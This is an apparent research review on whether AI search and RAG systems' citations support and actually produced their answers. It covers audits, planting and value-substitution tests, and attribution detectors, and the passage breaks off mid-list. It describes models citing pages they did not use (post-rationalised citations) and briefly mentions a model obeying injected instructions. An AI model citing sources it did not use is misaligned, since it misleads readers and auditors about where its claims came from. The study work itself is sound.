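DeepTRACE has eight measures. Three concern the text of the answer: whether it is one-sided, whether it is overconfident, and how much of it is relevant. Three concern the listed sources: how many the answer never cites, how many it needs, and how many relevant statements none of them supports. The last two concern citations, and Venkit and colleagues calculate them from two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records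 which sources support it. Then

citation accuracy = (citations where the source supports the statement) / (all citations)

citation thoroughness = (citations where the source supports the statement) / (all pairs where a source supports a statement)

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
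| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

A system can have fairly accurate citations and still leave most of its statements unsupported, because citation accuracy doesn't count statements that have no citation. These figures need some caution, because the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%, and three different measures for GPT-5's deep research mode are all exactly 87.5%. The large differences between products probably hold despite such errors, but the exact ranking might not.

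Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested newer models on harder material. They gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model judged the last two. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and only skims the page will therefore trust some citations that don't support their claims.

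More searching seemed to make citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links generally still worked and the cited pages were generally still on topic. They suspect that a model with many pages in its context mixes up which fact came from which page. Their test didn't rule out other explanations, such as longer reports making more detailed claims.

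The largest audit with human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 news questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other assistants exceeded 24%.

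When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical Radio France segment but linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information in the answer. The link worked, so checking only that the source existed would not have revealed the problem.

The study partly repeated a similar test the BBC had run a few months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the second. There may not have been another round since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures when it covered an EBU campaign that July.

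### Why the rates differ so much

Different audits have found failures in 11% of claims, 31% of answers, 23% to 61% of citations, and as many as 97.5% of statements. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

The rate of unsupported content depends on whether one counts claims, sentences or whole answers. In the Google data, only 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The rate for sentences falls between the two, since one unsupported detail makes a whole sentence fail.

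The rule for support also matters. Suppose that, in the example of the five claims about the Eiffel Tower, page C also mentions the 20-year permit.

| Method | Unsupported claims | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE: a claim's own citations, taken together | 4 and 5 | 40% |
| DeepTRACE: any listed source, taken singly | 2 and 4 | 40% |
| Google audit: all cited pages, taken together | 4 | 20% |

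ALCE and DeepTRACE give the same rate but fail different claims. ALCE's citation precision is 67%, but DeepTRACE's citation accuracy is only 33%, because neither B nor C supports claim 2 on its own. The Google audit's rule is the most lenient of the three, since it doesn't require the right link to be next to the right claim. ALCE's rule would be better for a reader who has to find the support.

Results also depend on the type of question. Half of the Google searches were about sport, and many had short factual answers. Venkit and colleagues chose questions that invite argument, and Onweller and colleagues chose ones that need material from many pages. The effect appears within the EBU's study alone, where journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting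 a trade war.

The age of the models probably explains part of the spread, but newer models aren't always better. In Onweller and colleagues' test, 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations were supported, compared with 77% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Even newer models are now in use, so the audits are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to current rates.

The judges also differ in strictness. Onweller and colleagues' judge had to fail any citation it was uncertain about, and it treated a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it. Xu and colleagues' judge could pass a claim with loose support. Rao and colleagues mention that DeepResearch Bench, the source of some of Onweller and colleagues' questions, measured citation accuracy at 78% to 94%. The models were different, but the difference in method may well account for much of the gap.

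### How far to trust an automatic judge

Researchers usually test an automatic judge by having people label a sample of the same citations. In ALCE, the entailment checker agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. It did worse on precision partly because it had no category for partial support. In DeepTRACE, the correlation between the language-model judge and human labels was 0.62 on 100 cases, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but do not report an agreement rate.

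Xu and colleagues report the best result. Their judge matched the final human label on 98 of 100 claims and was too generous on the other two. But the sample included only 20 claims for each label, so although the judge labeled all 20 omitted claims correctly, its error rate on such claims could still be, say, 10%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low rate. If p is the true share of unsupported claims, then

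measured rate = p × (share of unsupported claims the judge catches) + (1 − p) × (share of supported claims it wrongly fails)

Suppose that 10% of claims are unsupported and that the judge is right 85% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would mark 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22% of claims as unsupported, more than double the true rate. Most of the claims it marks as unsupported would be supported.

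An automatic judge's errors can also cancel out in the average. On one set of questions, ALCE's checker put ChatGPT's citation recall at 75.3% and human annotators put it at 74.7%, despite many disagreements over single sentences. An automatic judge may therefore be good enough for comparing two products but a poor basis for rejecting a particular citation. Someone auditing a single answer should read every cited page where the judge finds no support, and a sample of those it passes.

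A checker's scores are less trustworthy when a system has used the same checker to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the checker scored highest for recall. Recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% according to the checker, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to human annotators. Part of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the checker scored too high.

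The judge also needs the right text. Venkit and colleagues couldn't retrieve about 15% of the cited pages and left them out of the calculation. If some of those addresses were invented, leaving them out makes the citations look more accurate than they were. Paywalls can make citations look less accurate, because the judge may see only the opening paragraphs of an article that supports the claim further down. Saving a copy of the text the model received avoids both problems.

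### What a passed check leaves open

A claim may be false even if the cited page supports it, as when GPT-5.6 Luna cited an out-of-date PayPal article.

Passing this check also doesn't show that the model took the claim from the page. In an experiment designed for another purpose, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents. A separate program then searched Wikipedia for the passage closest to each sentence and attached it as a citation. On one set of questions, average citation recall (the share of sentences supported by their citations) was still 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model wrote with passages in view. An entailment checker receives only the claim and the passage, so it couldn't have distinguished these supported sentences from ones the model had based on a passage.

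## Testing whether the cited source produced the answer

A model can produce a claim from its weights and then cite a page that agrees with it. Such a post-rationalised citation can pass every check that the page exists and supports the claim.

Nobody can observe directly what caused a claim, so Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

- If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should give a different answer or arrive at the same one by another route.
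- If someone adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

Researchers have since designed an experiment for each condition. They change the fact in value substitution and add the irrelevant text in the planting test.

### Planting words in an uncited passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the planting test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG.

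1. Give the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and record its answer and citations.
2. Copy a cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, and add it to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for that phrase.
3. Ask again, and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the phrase.

When asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added the passage to the model's context. The model gave the same answer and also cited the Nixon passage.

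The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's headline claim, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, uses the highest of these rates. That figure is how often the model cited an altered passage, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. It also excludes the roughly one-third of reruns in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

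Command R+ cited an average of three passages for each statement, so it could cite a planted passage without dropping the others. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations remained and could still be faithful.

The test assumes that the planted words don't turn the passage into a real source. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited the altered passage and gave it that passage alone. It reproduced the phrase in only 14% to 21% of them. But when given only the passage it had originally cited, it reproduced the phrase in only about 30% to 40%, so the low rate for altered passages supports the assumption less than it first appears to.

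### A control for the planting test

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite a planted passage only in place of the real source.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still in the context.

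They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. The attributable rate is

P(model cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(model cites it | nothing planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite, the second term is known to be zero without further experiment, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input under the settings used. For a passage from an unrelated question, the term had to be measured, and the model cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

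The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If one counts citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited all of these passages before anything was planted in them and 79% to 90% of them afterwards. Planting therefore lowered the rate, though the second figure alone would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. If one counts only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues counted only those citations, so their 55% doesn't seem to be inflated by citations made for other sentences.

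The table gives the attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages. The other three models are search agents trained from the same Qwen model.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
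| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The same model followed the planted words on 14.0% of claims from Natural Questions and 2.9% of claims from RAGTruth. RAGTruth has web pages instead of Wikipedia passages, and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference matters. We can't predict much about how a model will cite on one set of questions from its rate on another.

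### Training on correct answers

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The agents earned rewards mainly for matching a reference answer. Training an agent to find answers in documents might also make it better at citing the documents it used.

Khan and Bhuyan found no measurable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch stayed close to the original model, with no consistent gain or loss. R-Search did worse on all four question sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it was not significant when they measured it in two other ways. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller gain.

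This is probably because the reward never depends on the citations, so an agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward whether or not it cites the right passage.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. An agent that would normally have searched again may have declined to answer instead. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The agents might cite more faithfully when they choose their own sources.

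Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. That could work, but they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore stray phrases there. Any such training would need a different test to check it.

### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation may move for a more innocent reason. The altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to cite its passages may just be following instructions. This explanation fits the Joker example fairly well, because the plot summary already mentions the Joker and, with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, comes close to making the claim. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

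Work on a model's internals gives some reason to think that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of opening a citation bracket.

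The citation depended largely on a match between names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, early layers of the network marked the name in the question as one the document had mentioned. Copying that mark between runs could restore or break the citation. The internal values at the position of the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model may compute whether to cite in parallel with the answer, without checking where the answer came from.

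A mechanism like that would explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But the evidence comes from one small model, mostly with a single document in its context, and van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer.

### Replacing a fact in the passages

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) introduces value substitution, which tests the claim instead of the citation. The method works as follows for the question "What year did the Eiffel Tower open?"

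1. Check that "1889" appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, and that it doesn't appear in the question.
2. Replace "1889" with "1893" everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Give the model the altered passages and ask the same question.
4. Classify the claim by the year in the new answer.

| Year in the new answer | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1893 | The claim came from the passages |
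| 1889 | The claim came from the model's weights |
| Neither, or both | Undecided |

Abbas and colleagues make one exception to the last row. They count the claim as coming from the passages if the answer includes the altered value with an objection that it looks wrong.

Leaving a passage's title unchanged can make the test overcount answers from memory. An earlier version of the experiment changed only the text below the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the researchers counted the answer as memory. An early check, made without seeing the automatic classifications, disagreed with them in 18 of 97 cases, and the unchanged titles explained 15 of those disagreements. When Abbas and colleagues changed the titles too, the share of claims counted as memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for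 Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A search-and-replace can miss indirect clues. If a passage mentions that the Eiffel Tower opened a hundred years after the French Revolution began, a model can work out 1889 even after every "1889" has been replaced. An auditor should read the altered passages for such clues before using them.

The auditor also needs to control what the model sees, because a model with a live search tool would fetch the true date again. This requires either saved copies of the original passages or a search tool that the auditor runs. If a product's answers vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat both the original and the altered version several times, since one changed answer could be chance.

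### How many claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues gave six open-weight models 800 factual questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
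| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Seeing a citation therefore gave a reader almost no information about whether the model had used the passages.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, but cited two of the altered passages, which dated it to 1866. It also answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, a false date it took from the altered passages, so that citation was faithful.

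Larger Qwen models tended to rely on memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more. The evidence for this trend comes mostly from the smallest and largest models, and the differences between the three largest are less clear. The type of model matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

The prompt also affects how often a model answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 5.4% of cases when the prompt contained no worked examples and in 12.6% when it contained four. The number of passages made no clear difference. On two other sets of questions, the model's rates were 4.5% and 2.4%, but these are based on only four and three memory claims, respectively.

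The method works only on claims that contain a number, and it left 19% to 24% of cases undecided. If the undecided cases differ from the rest, the rates could be too high or too low.

### Why checking support doesn't reveal the origin

Abbas and colleagues also tried to find the memory claims with an entailment checker, in case claims from memory had weaker support. They measured its success with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random memory claim as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers were no more useful.

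With ordinary passages, a model that answers from memory and then looks for a page to cite will usually find one that agrees. A checker given only the claim and the page can't tell whether the answer came from that page.

Abbas and colleagues use this argument to explain their result, but it doesn't fit their experiment well. They had altered the passages, so a claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory claims gave a value that appeared in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from passages. A good checker should detect that a claim gives 1037 and its source 1866, but theirs gave the memory claims a higher average support score than the claims from passages, 0.329 against 0.214.

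The experiment therefore mostly shows that small entailment checkers are bad at detecting a wrong date. A stronger model would probably detect many of these contradictions, but unaltered pages contain none to detect. Checking whether a source supports an answer can't establish that the answer came from that source, but the argument supports this conclusion more than the measured scores do.

### Where a citation lands and where a claim came from

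The two tests can disagree about the same answer. A model that takes every fact from its passages but chooses citations by matching names would fail the planting test, because its citations would follow the planted words even though nothing came from memory. A model that answers from memory but always cites the most relevant passage would pass the planting test and fail value substitution.

Qwen2.5-7B was tested in both ways. It followed planted words on 14.0% of claims from Natural Questions and answered from memory on 8.2% of claims in the main substitution experiment. The two tests used different questions and prompts, but there would be no reason to expect the figures to match even if those had been identical.

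Neither test identifies which passage a claim came from. Value substitution changes every passage that contains the fact, so it can show that the model used at least one of them, but not which one. The next step is to remove one passage at a time.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that does this. It removes a passage, generates the answer again, and calculates

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of cited passages)

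where both changes run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). They illustrate it with the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model had ten passages, answered correctly that both were American, and cited the two right ones. But removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones had a larger effect. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the answer more stable.

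Uncited passages can apparently change an answer more than cited ones, but the evidence is a single example from a model with 3 billion parameters. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal step when they ran the system on 7,405 questions, because it would have taken about eleven runs for each. The average influence in the example was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage changed nearly the whole answer. A small model may reword its whole answer after any change to its input and still reach the same conclusion. The system also sets its threshold near the median score, so it will label about half the passages influential even when none matters much.

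Removing one passage at a time can also miss passages that do matter. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) examined 51 questions for which Qwen-3 8B had at least two relevant passages. For 13.7% of them, removing either passage alone left the answer intact, but removing both made it fail. In one example, the model could identify the *Animorphs* book series from either of two articles, but chose a different series when both were removed. An auditor who removed each article in turn would have concluded that the model used neither.

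### Edits that a model won't believe

A model may use a passage for its original answer but not follow the passage once a value in it is altered. Value substitution would then wrongly classify the claim as recalled from memory. This error becomes more likely as the altered value becomes less plausible, an effect Abbas and colleagues measured by moving dates by different amounts.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
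|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main experiment) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims "from memory" more than tripled, although the questions and the model stayed the same. A model could reasonably accept a passage that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1893 but reject one that dates it to 1739. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence" rather than an answer's origin. The smallest change to the passage comes closest to measuring origin, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates of the share from memory for these two models than the figures from the main experiment.

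Larger models may be less likely to report a source's claim as written when it conflicts with what they believe. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what a model was likely to believe. They asked models to summarise each document, so the correct response was to report the claim either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 66.7% of the conflicting claims as written, 32.3 percentage points below its rate for the other claims and the largest gap of any model tested. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion.

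Claude often refused to summarise the many conflicting documents that contained dangerous or offensive claims, such as health misinformation. Refusing to summarise a document is different from replacing a date in it with a remembered one. Still, the result suggests another explanation for why larger Qwen models seemed to rely more on memory: they may have become less willing to accept false passages.

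### Results for frontier models

No one seems to have published results of either test for a current frontier model. Apart from Command R+, the models in these experiments had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues explain that closed models don't reveal the token probabilities their method needs, but only their detectors use those probabilities. Value substitution requires just the passages and the answers, so anyone who can supply their own passages through an API could run it.

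The closest result comes from Jain and Vedam, who also tested GPT-5.2 on 100 questions that required facts from more than one article. They removed one passage, preferably one the model had reported using. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69% to 48%, while Qwen-3 8B's fell from 58.5% to 28.5% on a larger set of questions. GPT-5.2 therefore kept about 70% of its accuracy, and Qwen-3 8B kept about half. GPT-5.2 may have remembered more of the answers, or it may have been better at working them out from the remaining passages. Testing GPT-5.2 with no passages would help separate these explanations, but Jain and Vedam report that test only for Qwen-3 8B.

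*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a more controlled RAG system on scientific questions, and concludes that the frontier models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 on citation faithfulness, against 0.758 for the controlled system. This measure scores how well the cited text supports the answer, not whether the model used that text to produce it. GPT-5.5 could have scored low because it answered from memory, but also because it misread its sources or cited the wrong ones.

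### Answers with two sufficient origins

When the model's memory and the page agree, the answer may not have come from only one of them. Data from Abbas and colleagues suggest that this is common. They tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could give each value without any passages, and compared that with how it responded when the passages contained a false value.

| | Followed the altered passage | Repeated the original value |
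|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without passages (220 claims) | 191 | 29 |
| Could not (205 claims) | 199 | 6 |

For the 191 claims in the top left, the model could produce the value from its weights but followed the passages when the two disagreed, so either the weights or the passages would have been enough to produce the answer. These claims make up 45% of the total, far more than the 8.2% that the test attributes to memory.

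Value substitution classifies all 191 answers as coming from the passages. That is correct for the altered run, where the passages contradicted the model's memory and the model followed the passages. In the original run, the passages agreed with the model's memory and may have added little to what it would have said anyway. The test shows which one the model follows when they conflict, but an auditor usually wants to know about an answer given when they agreed.

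Removing the passages doesn't show whether the answer came from them or from the model's memory. If the model still answers "1889" without a page about the Eiffel Tower, the page wasn't necessary. If it answers "1893" when the page gives that date, its memory didn't determine the answer either. This resembles the *Animorphs* case, where either article was enough, but an auditor who can delete both articles can't delete one fact from a commercial model's weights. The page and the weights may also have both contributed to the original answer by making "1889" more likely.

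Memory can also help a model use a passage without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles with invented ones. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about the real and invented versions. All nine did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details. But when they got these questions wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. The models seem to have reasoned better about familiar material, even though they weren't simply recalling the answers. The experiment involved no citations, but it suggests that even when a model draws its answer from the passage, what it learned in training can affect whether the answer is correct.

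Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should cite "model memory" when it answers from its weights, instead of attaching a page it didn't use. This would suit the 29 claims in the top right of the table, but citing only memory or only the page would mislead for the 191. For those, an auditor can report both results, for example that the model answers 1889 without a page and 1893 when given a page with that year.

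## Detecting the origin from probabilities and internal activity

To use value substitution, someone has to edit the passages and then have the model generate a new answer for each claim. A company could do this for a sample of its chatbot's answers, but not for every answer while a user waits. A detector would instead score the answer the model has already given.

Researchers have tried comparing the model's probabilities with and without the retrieved passages, removing passages a few at a time, and training a small classifier on the network's internal activity. To measure how well a detector works, they need claims whose origin they already know. Abbas and colleagues used value substitution to get such claims.

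### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

Suppose a model has written "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" with a page about the tower in its context. The auditor runs the finished sentence through the model twice, once with the page and once without it, and notes the probability of "1889" each time. Each run is a single forward pass, which is fast because the model doesn't generate anything. The context contrast is then

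contrast = log p(1889 | question, passages, answer so far) − log p(1889 | question, answer so far)

In a made-up example, the probability might be 0.90 without the page and 0.99 with it, a contrast of about 0.1. The page barely raised the probability, so the year could easily have come from memory. For the opening year of a village museum, the probability might rise from 0.01 to 0.99, a contrast of about 4.6, and the model could hardly have produced that year without the page.

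The detector that Abbas and colleagues prefer uses entropy instead, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

where the sum runs over every possible token t. A page that settles a question the model was unsure about lowers the entropy a lot. If the model was already sure, the entropy hardly changes.

Measuring this at the disputed word helps. A sentence has about a dozen tokens and only one or so contains the year, so averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the signal.

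Detection depends on the run without the passages. When Abbas and colleagues used only probabilities or entropies from the run with the passages, AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 on the five larger models, no better than guessing. Once the page is in the context, the model gives the year a high probability whether or not it could have produced the year without the page. A monitor that measures only the model's confidence while it answers therefore provides almost no information about the answer's origin.

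In practice, the word to examine is also unknown. Abbas and colleagues simulated this by scoring every number in an answer, about four on average, and keeping the most suspicious score. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The disputed number had the most suspicious score in 51% of answers, compared with the 26% expected by chance.

### Removing passages

Leave-one-out attribution gives each passage a score for how much the answer depends on it:

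score(s) = log p(answer | all passages, question) − log p(answer | all passages except s, question)

*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) applies the same idea to sentences. It removes one sentence at a time and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's whole probability distribution over words changes. Both versions need one forward pass with the full context and one for each item removed, so a context of 98 sentences takes 99 passes.

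ContextCite, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues devised, needs fewer passes because it removes many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into sentences and choose a random subset, giving each sentence an even chance of staying. Let v_i be 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Calculate f(v), the probability of the original answer given only the sentences that stayed.
3. Repeat this with 32 to 256 random subsets.
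4. Find weights w_i that predict the results from a simple sum:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i · v_i

The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 subsets, ContextCite traced the answer mainly to two sentences.

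Random subsets should also work better than leave-one-out when two sources contain the same facts, as the two *Animorphs* articles do, because a quarter of the subsets will leave out both.

ContextCite is good at finding which part of the context affected an answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context and the model obeyed them, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

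ContextCite is much worse at identifying claims from memory, which ought to get low scores for every part of the context. When Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 subsets for each claim, its AUROC for telling memory claims from passage claims was 0.507, about the same as guessing. They suggest that this is because ContextCite removes text, and the model can usually still produce the same answer from another passage or from its weights. Value substitution instead gives the model a rival answer, so it has to follow either the page or its memory.

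### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues scored ten methods on the same claims from six open-weight models.

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the disputed word | Change when the context is removed | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
| Entropy at the disputed word | Change when the context is removed | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
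| ConSens | The same contrast, over the sentence | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Sentence likelihood | The same contrast, over the sentence | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
| Sufficiency | How well the answer holds up with only the cited passage | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
| Leave-one-out, summed | Effect of removing each passage | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
| Leave-one-out, largest | Biggest effect of removing one passage | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
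| Necessity | Effect of removing the cited passage | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| Entailment checker | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
| TrustMargin | A likelihood margin for choosing between memory and evidence | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

The two contrasts at the disputed word did best, at about 0.79. The four methods that score passages reached 0.59 to 0.67. Where a method measures seems to matter more than which formula it uses, since the top two rows are statistically indistinguishable.

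The comparison has some weaknesses. Abbas and colleagues wrote their own versions of the published methods, so the originals might do better. They also specified which word the top two methods should examine. The smallest model contributed only six memory claims, and without it both top scores fall to about 0.77.

More worryingly, the entropy detector's score fell as the Qwen models grew, from 0.877 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.743 at 14 billion. Larger models answered from memory more often, so the detector did worst on the models with the most recalled answers to detect. The score may have fallen because larger models have already learned more of the facts in their passages, so a model having learned a fact is weaker evidence that it answered from memory.

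### What the model knew and what it used

The contrast measures whether the model could have produced the claim without the passages. An auditor wants to know whether it did.

A model is more likely to answer from memory if it learned the fact in training, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage on most of the facts it had learned. A detector that flags every learned fact as recalled will therefore mostly flag answers taken from the passage.

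With the claims split this way, the entropy detector did worse on facts the model could produce unaided, a group that included most of the memory claims. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.651 on those facts, compared with 0.812 on facts the model couldn't produce unaided and 0.776 overall. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal shows what the model "knew rather than what it used", and they call separating the two the open problem.

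They tried several ways around it. First, they shifted the passages' support towards a competing value, which should force the model to choose. This reached 0.656, slightly below the two controls. They then corrected for the possibility that some years are simply common, but this made detection worse. They also estimated the overall share of memory claims from the scores, without labels, and the estimates were far too high. Even a company that only wants an average rate for its product will need to run value substitution on a sample.

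### Reading hidden activity with a probe

A hidden state is the vector that a layer produces for a token. Hidden states could contain information about an answer's origin that doesn't appear in the output probabilities. Abbas and colleagues didn't test them, so their negative result for signals measured with the passages in place doesn't rule out that possibility.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state h and calculates

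p(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe's output matches the labels. The language model itself doesn't change.

The difficulty is getting labels. Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), used prompts that contradicted what the model believed, and labelled each answer by which side it took. Boer and colleagues object that a probe trained this way may learn how a model handles contradictions instead of where an answer came from. Their AttriWiki method makes sure that only one source is available:

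1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and pick a name in it, such as Mary Shelley in a passage about *Frankenstein*.
2. Test whether the model can supply the name without the full passage, using an invented dialogue, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success counts as knowing it.
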